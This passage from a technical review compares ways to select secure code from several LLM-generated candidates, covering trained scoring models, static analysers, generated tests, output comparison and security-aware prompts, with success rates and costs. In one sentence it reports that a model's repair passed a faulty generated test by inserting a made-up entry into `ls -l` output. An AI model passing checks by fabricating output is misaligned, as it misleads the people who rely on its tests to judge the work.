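Another option is to choose with a trained scoring model. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on vulnerable and fixed code to score a program block by block. They then used it to choose from 20 candidates for each CWEval task. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 32.7% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 41.6% to 54.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

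The paper describes the baseline as a ranking by probability, but picking one program for each of 119 tasks can't produce a score of 32.65% or 41.64%. Both scores match an average over all 20 candidates, so the baseline was probably a random pick. A general-purpose judge without security training achieved about half of the improvement, with scores of 38.7% and 47.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognising good code in general.

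### Analysers and tests as selectors

Choosing the program with the fewest static analyser findings was barely better than choosing at random in the SPLASH experiments. The analysers reported a relevant problem in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones, so most candidates tied at zero findings.

Analysers look slightly more useful on other datasets. The recall and precision that Firouzi and Ghafari report for 1,080 programs imply that discarding every program Semgrep flagged would have raised the secure share from 61% to about 70%, while doing the same with CodeQL would have raised it to about 68%. In Lunghi and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, analysers flagged 189 of 211 working programs. Of the 22 they didn't flag, 16 were secure (73%, against 55% overall).

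But these calculations mix programs from different tasks. An analyser that flags every answer to a risky task and no answer to a safe one would appear accurate in such data but be useless for choosing between two answers to the same task. The SPLASH comparison avoids this problem, so it is the better guide.

Security tests would be the ideal way to choose among the programs, but whoever writes them has to know which weakness to test for. Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, has a model write one functional test and one security test before it writes any code. If the program fails a test, the model proposes a repair. The system keeps the repair only if it passes a test the original failed and still passes every test the original passed.

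Across five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. According to CWEval's tests, 71 of them turned a failing program into one that worked and was secure, and 11 did the reverse. But 66 of the 71 improvements started from programs that didn't work, so the generated tests mostly caught functional errors. Some of the tests were wrong. One required the output of `ls -l` to include the name of the folder itself, and the repair passed it by adding a made-up entry.

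A general review pass also helps more with function than with security. In the same study, a reviewer model with no specific instructions about security could reject a program and trigger a new version, for up to three rounds. Averaged over the four open-weight models, the share of programs that worked rose from 73% to 79%, and the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71% to 75%.

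Comparing the candidates' outputs can also reveal errors without a correct answer to check against. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, run several programs for the same task on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must be wrong. With ten programs per task, this method detected an error on about two thirds of the tasks where the model made one, with no false alarms.

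The method is much less suited to security. A secure and an insecure program usually give the same output on ordinary inputs, so the inputs would have to include an attack. Even then, two secure programs might reject the attack in different ways, while programs with the same flaw would give the same output. If most candidates shared the flaw, keeping the majority's behaviour would discard the secure exception.

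### When every candidate has the same flaw

If none of the candidates is secure, the model has to write different code. Al Mamun and Uddin show how much a better prompt can help. Before any tests or repairs, SecGent finds descriptions of weaknesses that might affect the task and adds them to the prompt. The table compares one program written with this prompt to a perfect pick from five written with the ordinary prompt.

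| Model | Perfect pick from five, ordinary prompt | One program, added descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 89.4% |

For these three models, a single program written with relevant security information did at least as well as the best possible choice from five ordinary programs. Finding the descriptions took several calls to another model, but no human had to identify the weakness. The two approaches can also be combined, since five SecGent programs included a working and secure one more often than a single SecGent program succeeded.

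Generating five programs takes five times as many output tokens as generating one, and every candidate needs checking. Audit pressure took 20 to 35 minutes per 1,000 programs on one consumer graphics card, and the GPT-5.6 Sol judge cost $7.30 per 1,000. These amounts are small for single functions, but for agents, generating the candidates is the main expense. Jiang and colleagues point out that one run can involve dozens of tool calls, and that any changes it makes to its environment have to be undone before the next run.

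A team can use the same test set to choose a temperature and to estimate whether selection is worthwhile. With ten programs per prompt, it can calculate secure-pass@1 and secure-pass@5. The difference is the most that choosing from five programs could add. If the two scores are nearly equal, the team would do better to work on the prompt, constraints or further training.
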